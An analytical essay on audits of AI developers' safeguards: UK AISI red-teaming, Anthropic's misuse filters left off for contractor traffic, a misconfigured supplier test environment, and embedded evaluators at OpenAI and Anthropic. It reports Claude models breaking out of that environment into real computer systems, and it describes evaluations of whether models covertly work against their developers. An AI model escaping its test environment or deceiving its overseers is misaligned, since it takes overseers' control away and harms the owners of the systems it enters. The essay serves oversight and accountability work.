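Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI. NIST confirmed that the work took place but referred readers to the companies' own posts for the improvements that followed. Government involvement makes it less likely that OpenAI misdescribed the findings, since CAISI would know, but a company can still choose which findings to describe.

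The same OpenAI post describes a longer arrangement with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The institute's staff met with OpenAI's staff about once a week and submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. After OpenAI strengthened a safeguard, the institute attacked it again. By the end, the institute considered the whole system substantially stronger. The testing concerned misuse by customers, but security auditors could also try to break a system again after the company repairs it. No outsider had done this with OpenAI's monitoring system when METR and Redwood published their summary.

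### The filters that did not run on contractors' chats

None of these reviews was aimed at the two failures that Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026. In the first, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access through the platforms where contractors rate and talk to Anthropic's models, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, but according to The Next Web, Anthropic admitted that many vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about.

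No public account describes a limited audit of these filters, so whether one would have caught the gap can only be inferred. A setting meant only for internal use had turned the filters off, but the scope boundary probably explains why nobody noticed. Anthropic later wrote that its February 2026 risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". An auditor who took the scope from that report would have tested the filters on customers' traffic, found that they worked there, and reported no exceptions.

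A wider scope alone would not have been enough. She would have found nothing wrong in the filters' log, because the same setting had stopped the logging, and a random sample of 60 exchanges could easily have missed the contractors' chats if they were a small share of the total.

Two simple tests would probably have caught the gap in filter coverage. The auditor could have compared the number of exchanges Anthropic's models handled with the number the filters checked, and seen a difference of hundreds of thousands a day. Or she could have listed every platform that offers the models and tested each one with a harmless message that should set off the filter. The first test depends on a complete traffic count and the second on a complete list of platforms, but neither requires much knowledge of biology.

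After finding the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

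This is reasonably good evidence that no disaster happened, but it depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises misuse. The Next Web does not mention anyone reading a sample of the transcripts the model had passed as harmless, which would have been the obvious way to check. Anthropic drew a more worrying conclusion about its other controls, writing that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also raised its estimate of the risk in February from very low to low.

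The contractors who got hold of an access key in April 2026 exposed a different weakness, this time in detection. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but heard about it from an outside tip after the route had been open for several weeks. An auditor who tested only the response would have correctly reported an excellent result and missed the slow detection.

### The test environments that were open to the internet

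The second failure, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, was the misconfigured outside test environment from which Claude models broke into real computer systems. Anthropic had removed some of the models' usual safeguards for these tests, so the environment needed to be especially secure. Anthropic later admitted it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration.

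Anthropic had made an unusually large effort to improve its security only months before. In April, it began a company-wide programme that took priority over other work, including research, and it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also set its own computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. The company wrote afterwards that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

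If an auditor had tested the limits on outbound traffic at Anthropic's own clusters that June, she would probably have found that they worked. Her report would have been accurate, but it would not have covered the outside supplier's environment, where no such limit was working. Most likely, therefore, the control failed in the supplier's environment, and Anthropic did not see the failure because it was outside the boundary.

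Anthropic says that its internal security was not a contributing factor. This is true if security means only protecting its own systems. But Anthropic chose to run models with reduced safeguards in someone else's environment, and checking that environment first would also have been a security control. If the audit had covered every place where Anthropic's unreleased models run, an auditor could have found the problem in a few minutes by trying to connect to the internet from there.

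Anthropic now asks its testing partners to commit to blocking internet access by default, verifying the configuration before every evaluation, and monitoring each run in real time. Its post doesn't mention anyone checking that they do so. A limited audit would be well suited to checking this, because the criteria are clear and each test is short.

Several developers may also have shared the weakness. OpenAI says that Irregular, a testing firm, notified it on 29 July of an incident involving OpenAI's models in the firm's security evaluations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to a report naming Irregular as the source of the misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If that is right, an audit of this one supplier could have protected all three developers. Full-scope audits of the developers might have missed the problem if they had covered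 only the developers' own systems.

Monitoring greatly affected how quickly anyone noticed the incidents. On 28 July, during separate tests of OpenAI's models, UK AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and OpenAI says staff contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. It began the investigation that uncovered its three incidents because OpenAI had disclosed an incident. Mowshowitz argues that this undermines the August risk report, which relies partly on the claim that Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved. The objection is strong for evaluations run by outsiders but weaker for Anthropic's internal coding agents, which the company monitored more closely.

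Anthropic asked METR for an independent review of the incidents. In October, the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that METR's investigation was under way.

### Embedded evaluators

The incidents of that summer also led to a more ambitious kind of review, in which independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee. Anthropic pledged to allow this in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

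| Evaluator | What it will examine | Published terms | Bearing on the company's own security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, at Anthropic | How Anthropic builds and deploys its models | Access comparable to an employee's; standards for access and reporting not settled | Unclear |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports | Some, since it treats models as possible insiders |
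| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by trial and error | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access | The most, if a planned second test of internal monitoring goes ahead |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | Little |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some published | Little |

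The announced scopes mostly concern how models behave. None of OpenAI's four assessments includes a test of whether a person could steal the weights. METR's second test of monitoring comes closest, and OpenAI describes that agreement as preliminary. OpenAI still counts these assessments towards its commitments under the White House Accord, so at least one signatory thinks narrow reviews can help meet the Accord's commitments.

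#### Who pays, and what else they sell

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation. The two companies already had a joint business group through a partnership announced in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture would have trouble meeting that condition, and if it published a damaging report, it could lose much more than the evaluation fee. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work.

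METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies provide access to their models and the computing credits to run them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, also takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Goodfire is a company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire refused. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work.

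An unpaid reviewer still depends on the developer for access. METR can't study OpenAI's next training run unless OpenAI invites it back, so it has some reason to be tactful. This is probably a weaker pressure than the prospect of losing a large commercial partnership, and a nonprofit whose reputation depends on candour also has a reason to resist it.

#### What the evaluators may see

Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff whom Transluce sends. Transluce may request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It takes disputes to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but can also go directly to the committee. Transluce says its access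 is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive the people overseeing them. Its access at OpenAI covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

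In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help reviewers find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

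Some of these limits make sense on security grounds, since an AI developer's Slack messages, for example, probably contain valuable research ideas. The list of approved employees is harder to defend that way, because an engineer can, without revealing any research, tell a reviewer that people ignore a rule. Choosing which employees a reviewer can speak to can weaken a review in the same way as choosing which controls the reviewer examines.

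#### What they may publish

Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Such a rule would make a security auditor's work harder but still possible. If an engineer told her about a shared administrator account, she could look for it in the login records and report what she found. She would need the company's confirmation only if the records were missing, which is when the engineer's testimony would matter most.

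OpenAI may request redactions to both Apollo's and Transluce's reports, but both organizations can tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions. This is an improvement on the July review. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. Transluce has also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the board's safety committee will receive the unredacted findings. The public could therefore receive a clean report on released models while the committee reads about serious problems in an unreleased one.

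Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and the evaluators are credible, but he thinks the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Both judgements seem right. The evaluators will see material that outsiders have rarely seen, but OpenAI can tighten or relax the terms. A court has stronger powers than an embedded evaluator, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand over documents that it could refuse to give the evaluator. California sued the company in November, alleging about 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

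An audit of who opened the model weights would avoid most of these disputes if the auditor could question any engineer who maintains the storage logs or the approval software, including those the developer had not listed.
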